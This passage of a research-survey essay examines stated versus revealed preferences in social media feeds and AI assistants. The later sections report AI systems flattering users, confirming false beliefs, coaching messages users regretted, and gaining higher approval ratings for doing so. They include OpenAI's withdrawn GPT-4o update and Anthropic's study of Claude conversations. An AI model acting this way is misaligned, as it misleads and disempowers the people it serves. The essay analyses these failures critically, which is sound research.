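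The audit describes an older version of Twitter, which became X in July 2023 and has since changed its ranking. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) audited a slightly earlier period, the American midterm elections of 2022. It found that the algorithm affected how partisan and how reliable people's feeds were, but that these effects were small compared with the differences between people who followed left-leaning accounts and those who followed right-leaning ones.

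The follow list looks like a good signal of what users want because they choose it deliberately, but an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 complicates this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among those who had been on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on political opinions.

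The follow lists help explain the difference. Among the former chronological users, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm even after it was turned off. Follow lists, and the chronological feeds that audits use as a baseline, therefore partly reflect earlier recommendations. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, even where engagement increased.

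Feeds could instead rank posts for the good of society. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking moved up posts that expressed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable. A third added news from credible sources on topics the user already followed.

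Together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. So a feed can become a little better for public life without losing much engagement, even if its users like it a little less. None of the rankings aimed at what individual users wanted, and users may not share a goal even when it is a worthy one.

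### Actual and ideal preferences

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of two targets for the same person. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants said how likely they were to read each article now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they *actually* wanted to read it and how much they would *ideally* want to.

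The researchers picked ten of these articles as possible recommendations, choosing ones for which the two ratings tended to differ. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict a person's actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating. Both models used the person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to those 42 articles. Each then got one recommendation: the article the first model predicted they would most want to read, the article the second model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random pick. They could choose to read the recommended article or one drawn at random from the ten, but everyone in fact read the recommended article and then answered more questions.

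Both kinds of personalized recommendation beat the random one on every measure. Khambatta and colleagues compared the two kinds using the 2,504 people for whom the models' recommendations differed. The scores are on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Measure | Matched to actual preference | Matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
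| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, and the model of ideal preferences one with personal finance tips. People clicked on the first kind more and enjoyed it more, but felt better off after the second. A test of engagement would therefore have picked the wrong model for anyone who cares whether people feel better off. Of the people offered their predicted ideal article, 60% chose a random one instead, although as a group they rated the recommendation more helpful.

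The two recommenders had the same answers about the same 42 articles and differed only in what the researchers trained them to predict, so this result is about the choice of target rather than the choice of signals. A company could aim at ideal preferences without collecting new information about every user. It would need a sample of people willing to say what they ideally want, so that a model could learn which reactions go with those preferences.

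Both targets were ratings that people gave in a survey, and even the "read now" answers were statements of intention, so this is not a comparison of statements with behavior, though people often describe it that way. People could evidently report two separate wants, one that predicts what they'll click on and one that predicts what they'll be glad to have read. If a survey asks only "do you want this?", they have to guess which want the question refers to.

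In the training sample, the two models picked different articles for about half of the people. For that half, the ideal model's pick scored 15 points higher than the actual model's pick on ideal preference and only 4 points lower on actual preference. Compared with giving everyone the article with the highest average rating, personalization raised actual ratings by 6.6 points but ideal ratings by only 3.2. This suggests that people's ideals are more alike than their actual preferences. If so, a feed could partly serve those ideals without knowing much about each person.

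There are reasons to be cautious about the "better off" ratings. Even the ideal articles scored 3.91, just below the middle of the scale, so people felt less badly served rather than well served. They answered immediately after reading, before they could save any money with the finance tips, and some may have thought that finance tips *ought* to leave them better off. Nobody had to pay the $2.19, and people usually overstate such amounts. Each person also read only one article, which took about two minutes. Someone shown only ideal articles for a month might well leave for a platform with more gossip.

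### Anchoring behavior to a signal of value

A platform ranks too many posts to ask users about each one. The anchoring method from the first section instead uses a rare, trusted signal, such as a click on "See less often," to interpret the common signals.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Suppose users press the button on 5% of the posts they don't value and never on a post they do value. Let $A$ be 1 if the user presses the button, and let $B$ be some other behavior, such as watching the video. If the chance of pressing it on an unwanted post is the same whether or not the person did $B$, then

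$$P(V=0 \mid B) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid B)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0)}.$$

If users press the button on 2% of the posts whose video they watched, then 40% of those posts were unwanted and 60% were valued. If they press it on 0.5% of the posts they retweeted, then 10% of those were unwanted and 90% were valued. A retweet should therefore count for more than a view, and the designer does not have to guess the weights.

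The assumption in that calculation is often wrong. People may need to open a post before they can tell that they don't want it, so button presses are more common after a click. Suppose users press the button on 4% of the posts they clicked on. If they press it on 5% of the unwanted posts they clicked on, as the formula assumes, then 80% of the clicked posts were unwanted and a click is a bad sign. But if they press it on 10%, only 40% were unwanted and a click is a mildly good sign.

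Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method to millions of users' responses to Twitter notifications in 2020. When their model ignored the connection between opening a notification and pressing the button, a click implied a 32% chance that the user valued the tweet, below the 50% they had started from. When they included the connection, the chance rose to 65%. It was 84% for following a link in the tweet, 93% for replying, and 95% for lingering for more than 12 seconds.

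The figure for replies is doubtful because angry users reply too, and the later audit found that engagement ranking promotes anger. But someone who is enjoying an argument, or can't leave it alone, has no reason to press "See less often" during it. If the anchor misses a kind of unwanted content, the method will count the behavior that goes with it as a sign of value.

The estimates also depend on comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that an algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, which is convenient, but surely some random ones were welcome. They checked that the resulting order of behaviors was plausible, and proposed comparing the estimates with users' survey answers as a further test. Khambatta and colleagues' ideal ratings could be used for that comparison, and could perhaps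 anchor the estimates better than the assumption does.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Users could also tell the platform their values and have it rank posts accordingly. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X with the same 19 values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for personal advice. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value $v$ a weight $w_v$ between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

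$$s = \sum_v w_v x_v,$$

where $x_v$ is the post's score for that value. Suppose the nurse gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth −0.5. A story about a patient's recovery that scores 5 for caring gets 5 points. A post about negotiating a raise that scores 6 for wealth gets −3. A friend's post about taking a better-paid job to support her parents, with 4 for each, gets 2 and lands in between.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a values questionnaire. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value important to them. Asked which feed contained more of that value, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 90% for caring but 62% for freedom to choose one's own actions, which may be harder to recognize in a post.

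In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change. Later, those who had moved one slider recognized their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had moved more than one. Users who can't recognize the result of their settings can't easily correct them, so more control may not always be better.

The slider settings also differed from the questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39 among the 47 people who could adjust every value. Some of that gap is noise, but people may reasonably want a feed that doesn't match their values. The nurse can care deeply about her patients and want to see cooking videos after a twelve-hour shift. A feed built from her stated values would then miss what she wants to watch, and a system that used her questionnaire for every purpose would be generalizing too far.

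The order of posts in the value-ranked feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06, where 1 would mean the same order). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. That may be too strong. All the posts had already come through X's algorithm, so the comparison excludes the posts it had filtered out, and a random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero. More importantly, the experiments tested whether people could recognize the value-ranked feed, with a bonus for doing so, but not whether they preferred it or would have been happier with it after a week.

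Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked about satisfaction in a small study of Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but didn't engage with them significantly more.

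The researchers interviewed only people whose answers showed a gap, 20 in all, meaning that they had engaged with a kind of low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. This criterion is easy to meet, since ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each. Because everyone interviewed had a gap, the interviews can't show how common it is, but they give some idea of what it is like. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more.

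In the interviews, each participant arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and compared it with the same posts ranked by total engagement. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying, and the top posts in those feeds came from more trustworthy sources. Their feeds also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed, unlike the stated-preference feeds in the Twitter audit.

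Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences needn't produce echo chambers. But the two studies asked different questions. Twitter users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like the one in front of them, while the interviewees explained to a researcher what would be good for somebody else, using posts the researchers had balanced politically. People may well recommend a wider range of posts to others than they would choose for themselves. The comparison suggests that people answer according to taste when asked about a single post and according to principle when asked about a whole feed, so a platform that wants users' considered views should probably ask about the feed.

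### Stated interests and news clicks

Most platforms already ask users for a list of topics, which is simpler than asking for their values. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared such lists with the clicks of 698 users of a news app from January to June 2026. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had selected.

The baselines make that result less impressive. When Park gave each user somebody else's list of interests, the figure was still 62%, because many people choose and click on the same popular categories. With random lists that matched each category's overall popularity, it was 55%. A person's own list therefore improved on a stranger's by about 16 percentage points.

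Park also measured how closely each list matched the person's three most-clicked categories. The measure divides the number of categories that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If the nurse selects health, politics and travel but clicks mostly on health, celebrities and weather, one category out of five appears in both, so her score is 0.2. The median score in the study was also 0.2. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for a stranger's list.

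Of the clicks, 65% came through headline sections and only 14% through category tabs that users had opened themselves, so they are weak evidence that people don't know what they want to read. Someone who opens the app to check the news will click on whatever is at the top, and on election day that will be politics. The categories users clicked on most had more weight in their profiles when the clicks came from category tabs than when they came from headlines. Many users also had so few clicks that their "top three" categories meant very little, and agreement was better, at 0.30, among users with at least five clicks.

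The data also don't show whether people read the articles they clicked on, or whether they were glad they had. So the mismatch could mean that stated interests are incomplete, that clicks are a poor guide to interest, or both. Park's results show that stated interests help somewhat on a prediction test, but the results provide very little evidence for an endorsement test, because nobody asked the users which articles had been worth opening.

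### Telling a feed what you want

A list of topics can't express a wish such as "local politics, but no polls." Some platforms now let users put such wishes in their own words. In February 2026, Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduced a tool for Threads, the company's rival to X. A user writes a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Other users can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

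Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt that adds or removes interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Instagram extended its own controls to the main feed in June, but Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. The omission is telling because a chronological feed would satisfy that request. Lindsey Gamble's *Threads Tests 'Dear Algo' Feature* lists "Manage Topics" on TikTok and "Customize Your Feed" on YouTube as part of the same trend.

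There is little evidence on whether these controls make anyone happier. Meta's announcement describes how the Threads tool works but gives no results. Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) introduced settings for seeing more or less video, favoring long articles and muting keywords. It says the company doesn't design its feed to maximize scrolling, and cites as evidence nearly 800,000 paid subscriptions that came through the app in six months. A paid subscription shows more commitment than a click, but those people subscribed before the new settings existed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues see promise in letting people describe their values in words, but leave open how an interface should help them think about what to write.

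A useful trial would give the control to a random half of users and ask both halves, a few weeks later, which feed they would keep. Its designers would also have to decide what the system does when requests and behavior conflict. If someone asks for less celebrity gossip but clicks on every gossip piece that still appears, a system that keeps learning from clicks will gradually undo the request.

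Because requests on Threads last only three days, behavior prevails over stated wishes in the long run. The limit suits Meta's own examples, such as wanting more posts during a basketball game or fewer about a show one hasn't caught up on. It works much less well for lasting wishes, and the public format discourages people from stating some of them. The nurse might like to see fewer posts about the other city while she makes up her mind, but she can hardly ask for that where her current employer can read it.

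## Ratings and records from AI assistants: approval and later regret

Many AI assistants have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. OpenAI used clicks on those buttons as an extra reward when it trained an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, released in April 2025. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

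OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, is more detailed and more careful about causes.

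OpenAI's update combined the new thumbs-based reward with other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, and the company was not certain which had caused the problem. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-based reward had probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory had increased sycophancy in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from those ratings.

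Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and a small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose training gives each answer the reward

$$r = (1-w)\,m + w\,t,$$

where $m$ is the main reward, $t$ is the predicted share of thumbs-ups, and $w$ is the weight on the thumbs. A frank answer has $m = 0.80$ and $t = 0.70$. A flattering one has $m = 0.70$ and $t = 0.90$.

| What the company changes | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
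|---|---|---|
| Nothing ($w = 0$) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Adds the thumbs with $w = 0.25$ | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| Makes another change that raises the flattering answer's $m$ to 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Makes both changes | 0.775 | 0.7875 |

The frank answer wins after either change alone, but the flattering one wins after both.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

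That trial was a poor check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it partly measured what the model had just been trained to improve. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should get more of them in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI said afterwards that behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the metrics looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, though it didn't explain in either account how it would measure this. Finally, it promised to let users choose among several default personalities, which solves the problem only for users who don't choose a flattering one.

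### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related harms in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They call a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An assistant can therefore disempower someone who is delighted with it.

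Suppose the nurse suspects that her manager wants to push her out. An assistant that confirmed this without evidence could distort her beliefs. If it told her that a good daughter would never move away, it could replace her own judgment of what she owes her parents. If it wrote an angry resignation letter and she sent it unchanged, her action might not reflect what she values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next. The researchers therefore measured mostly the *potential* for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. One Claude model screened out conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

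| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind varied by topic. It was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

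These rates are only rough. The grading model was within one level of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a grader that called every conversation mild would also be within one level unless the human said "severe." Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise, and add that other assistants, with different behavior and users, may have quite different rates.

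Users usually took an active part, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and Claude did as they asked. When Claude distorted someone's beliefs, it was most often by agreeing with what they already thought, and much less often by making things up.

### Higher ratings for flagged conversations

To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers graded another 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the thumbs-up rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

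Part of this lead may come from timing. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common, especially from about June 2025. Flagged conversations were therefore more likely to come from months when ratings were higher overall. The best months were 3.9 points above the overall average, so timing alone could account for a lead of up to 3.9 points. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, but they compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, which doesn't account for timing.

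The people who click these buttons also aren't typical users, and they rate only the conversation they had, so we don't know how they would have rated a more careful answer. The safest conclusion is that users didn't rate these conversations lower, even though an evaluator relying on thumbs ratings would need them to.

Anthropic's reward model didn't penalize disempowering replies either. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such a reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. The model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it apparently lacked the strong bias that raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have given it.

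In one of these conversations, a user who has a report due and a pile of laundry, and who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies the researchers compare recommend eating first. The reward model gave a higher score to the reply that only gives orders, which the researchers' grader had classified as disempowering, than to the one that ends by returning the decision to the user.

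That preference seems to do little harm. The user wanted to stop deliberating and would probably still stand by the request later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "you know best," and that high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. People might therefore endorse some of the flagged conversations on reflection.

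### Regret and continued belief

In some transcripts, users came back and told Claude what happened afterwards. In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their own values after relying on Claude, and 0.048% contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief.

In the rated conversations, the share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

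The low ratings for bad actions show that users who regret something click thumbs-down. This is useful to know, but it doesn't establish that ratings detect bad actions and miss bad beliefs. The researchers often identified a bad action by the user's regret, and someone who has just complained to Claude is likely to give a low rating. Users who acted badly on Claude's advice and never noticed wouldn't be in this category.

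In one set of about 50 cases, Claude drafted or coached messages that users then sent to people they were dating, former partners or relatives. Many users immediately regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Some of that regret was surely about the result, since the messages often led to rejection or a worse quarrel. But "it wasn't me" could be just as true of a message that had worked.

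Another set of about 50 cases involved people who had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. They thanked Claude with phrases like "you've opened my eyes." Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most still held the false belief, which made their actions seem sensible, so they had no regret to report.

Reflective endorsement requires adequate information, so the approval of someone who is still deceived doesn't count, however sincere or lasting it is. Measuring regret can reward an assistant for being more deceptive. Suppose two assistants each give bad advice to 100 people. With the first, 60 people discover the error and regret following the advice. With the second, only 20 do, because it is more convincing. A company that compared regret rates would choose the second.

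The researchers point out that the true numbers are probably higher. They looked at each conversation separately, and someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never mention it or may start a new chat to talk about something else. Also, to protect users' privacy, a model wrote the case descriptions by summarizing groups of transcripts, and its summaries weren't always faithful to the originals.

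### Experiments that vary the flattery

People who ask for reassurance may differ from people who don't, so conversation records can't show how sycophancy affects users. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ratings made models more sycophantic, but they didn't set out to test the effects of sycophancy on users. Other researchers have tested these effects by randomly assigning people to more and less sycophantic assistants.

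Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be wrong. Responses from eleven language models described the poster as not at fault in an average of 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind as if it were their own, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table gives the effects of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

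| Measure | Dispute from the forum | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions by these measures would have released the sycophantic one, even though it made participants less willing to apologize.

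The second experiment is more realistic, but unlike in the first, nobody judged who was at fault in the conflicts. Participants chose conflicts similar to ones in which the forum had blamed the poster, but some participants may still have been in the right, and for them becoming surer of it was not a mistake. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologized.

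It's also hard to tell whether agreement raised people's confidence or disagreement lowered it, because the comparison reply in the first experiment told them they were wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, avoided this problem by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several views without taking sides. In a supplementary study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the criticism in their comparison reply, although the two studies didn't measure exactly the same things.

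In the three-week main trial of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or talked every other day about relationships, careers or habits with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better after conversations, found them more helpful and felt more understood.

But by the end, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They hadn't spent less time with others. The researchers suspect that the AI changed their standard of comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed that measure as exploratory in advance, so the finding needs repeating.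 If it holds up, a rating of the conversation would not capture this effect, since the conversation itself was pleasant.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging version were more likely to mention objective advice, so the choice partly depended on what people wanted from the conversation. Nearly half preferred another version, and a company that made the majority's choice the default for everyone would be giving these people an AI they had decided against.

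More sycophancy doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They first had a simulated user push back on each version's answers to factual questions. Under that pressure, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

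Each of 200 people then used one of the four versions to discuss three political questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Another 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. It agreed with the user 71.7% of the time on one benchmark of contested opinions.

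People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, although those who talked with the accurate one were more likely to become less confident than those who talked with the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly either. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

Naveed and Fain note that people in an international survey named truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. Their own result is imperfect evidence of a gap between stated and revealed preferences, because the accuracy scores came from factual questions with a correct answer, while participants judged the models on policy opinions and email feedback. Participants may have disliked being contradicted about a four-day week, where the model had no special claim to be right, and still want it to hold firm on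 facts.

### When an assistant changes what people choose

Whom people turn to for support also depends on what the assistant has already done, so a company that tracks this behavior instead of ratings may not avoid these problems. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Both the AI and the human listener had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

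Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. It would be natural to conclude that five minutes with an AI draws people toward it, but the number of participants who had preferred each partner beforehand suggests otherwise:

| Conversation partner | Preferred an AI before | Preferred an AI after |
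|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Nearly all of the change came from people who had talked with a human. They found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected, and many decided they would talk to one again. Talking with an AI raised people's opinion of its emotional support but hardly changed the overall share who preferred it. The before and after questions differed, since the first was about the coming conversation and the second about some future experience. Still, the experiment shows that a few minutes with either partner can change what people say they'll choose.

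A 28-day study with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift toward AI. Participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
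| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The impersonal group also used ChatGPT every day, so the difference came from talking to it about personal things, not from familiarity alone. The figures cover the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who met the study's requirements, and people who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to drop out. The figures also describe what people said they would choose, and nobody checked whom they later turned to.

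Suppose the nurse first asks an assistant about rents and, a month later, tells it about her arguments with her sister. Its records would show a growing preference for confiding in an AI. That preference may be real, and she may have good reasons for it, such as finding that the assistant doesn't judge her. But a company that treats those records as evidence of what she wanted all along overlooks its own influence on what she wants.

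Even a rating of a single conversation depends on more than what the assistant wrote. In the five-minute experiments, people rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable than the human listener only if they had asked for an AI. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. A low rating from the nurse may therefore reflect a preference for talking to her sister.

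### Tasks where ratings are informative

Even when explaining the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said thumbs data was still often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can tell whether an answer is too long, misses the question or ignores the format they asked for. They are also the best judges of whether they like its tone, which is one reason to collect ratings from each person rather than rely on a general standard.

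Ratings should work best when users can check the result before rating it. If the nurse asks for a spreadsheet of rents and the formulas return errors, she'll notice within seconds. Programmers can run the code they get. Software conversations also have a low rate of disempowerment potential, so users there are less likely to approve of responses that undermine their judgment about their own lives.

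Approval can mislead on technical subjects too. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help on a technical task could keep users from correcting their own misconceptions. Code can run perfectly and still compute the wrong thing, and a user who doesn't know the difference will rate it highly. The rating's reliability depends on whether that user can detect this kind of error, and a beginner often can't.

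People usually rate personal advice before they know how it turned out. The nurse can say at once whether a draft message to her sister sounds like her, but she can't yet say whether sending it is wise. A company could therefore count her thumbs-up as evidence about the wording and give it little weight when judging the advice.

If a company threw out all ratings of personal advice, it would lose the complaints of people who regretted what they sent, which are among the most valuable ratings it gets. But a thumbs-down can also come from someone who has just heard something true and unwelcome. To find out which it was, the company has to look at the conversation or ask the user again later.

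## Studies in which people reconsider their choices

Asking a user again later is more informative if the user has noticed something in the meantime. Some economists and psychologists deliberately prompt this by showing a person two of their own conflicting statements or choices side by side and letting them change one, both or neither. The result is closer to reflective endorsement than a click or a quick rating is, because the person has at least seen the conflict.

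### A theorist who broke his own rule

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice around the *sure-thing principle*, which holds that if two options give you the same result in some event, that event shouldn't affect your choice between them. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. It helps to imagine that one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

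| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage chose gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you take, so under his principle they shouldn't affect the choice. Without that column, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4, so anyone who takes 1 should also take 3.

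When Savage saw this, he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens by quoting him, "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error."

Savage could have given up the principle instead. Allais thought it reasonable to pay extra for certainty, which only gamble 1 offers. Savage could also have kept both the principle and his choices, and put up with the conflict.

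If the person changes his choice, a system that learned from his behavior has learned a mistake. If he drops the principle instead, a system that followed it would have picked gambles he didn't want. If he changes neither, it's unclear whether he would want the system to follow his choices or his principle.

### People who kept their inconsistent choices

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people make choices, read an argument against the pattern they had chosen, and choose again. The most common pattern afterwards was still to break the principle.

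The choices were hypothetical and the sample was tiny, but the result has held up. When two economists repeated the test with 147 people and real money, 60 broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 broke it afterwards. Many individuals still changed their minds. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 who had broken the principle, and 31 of the 87 who had followed it switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument.

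People's conclusions in that experiment depended partly on which argument they read. An assistant that helps a user reflect also chooses which arguments to present, so it could lead some users to either conclusion without telling them anything false.

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, in which participants read and rated arguments for both positions. They found the argument against the principle more compelling, yet in Allais's problem most of them made choices that fit the principle. Even after these people had read both sides, a designer who wanted to know what they endorsed would get a different answer from their ratings than from their choices.

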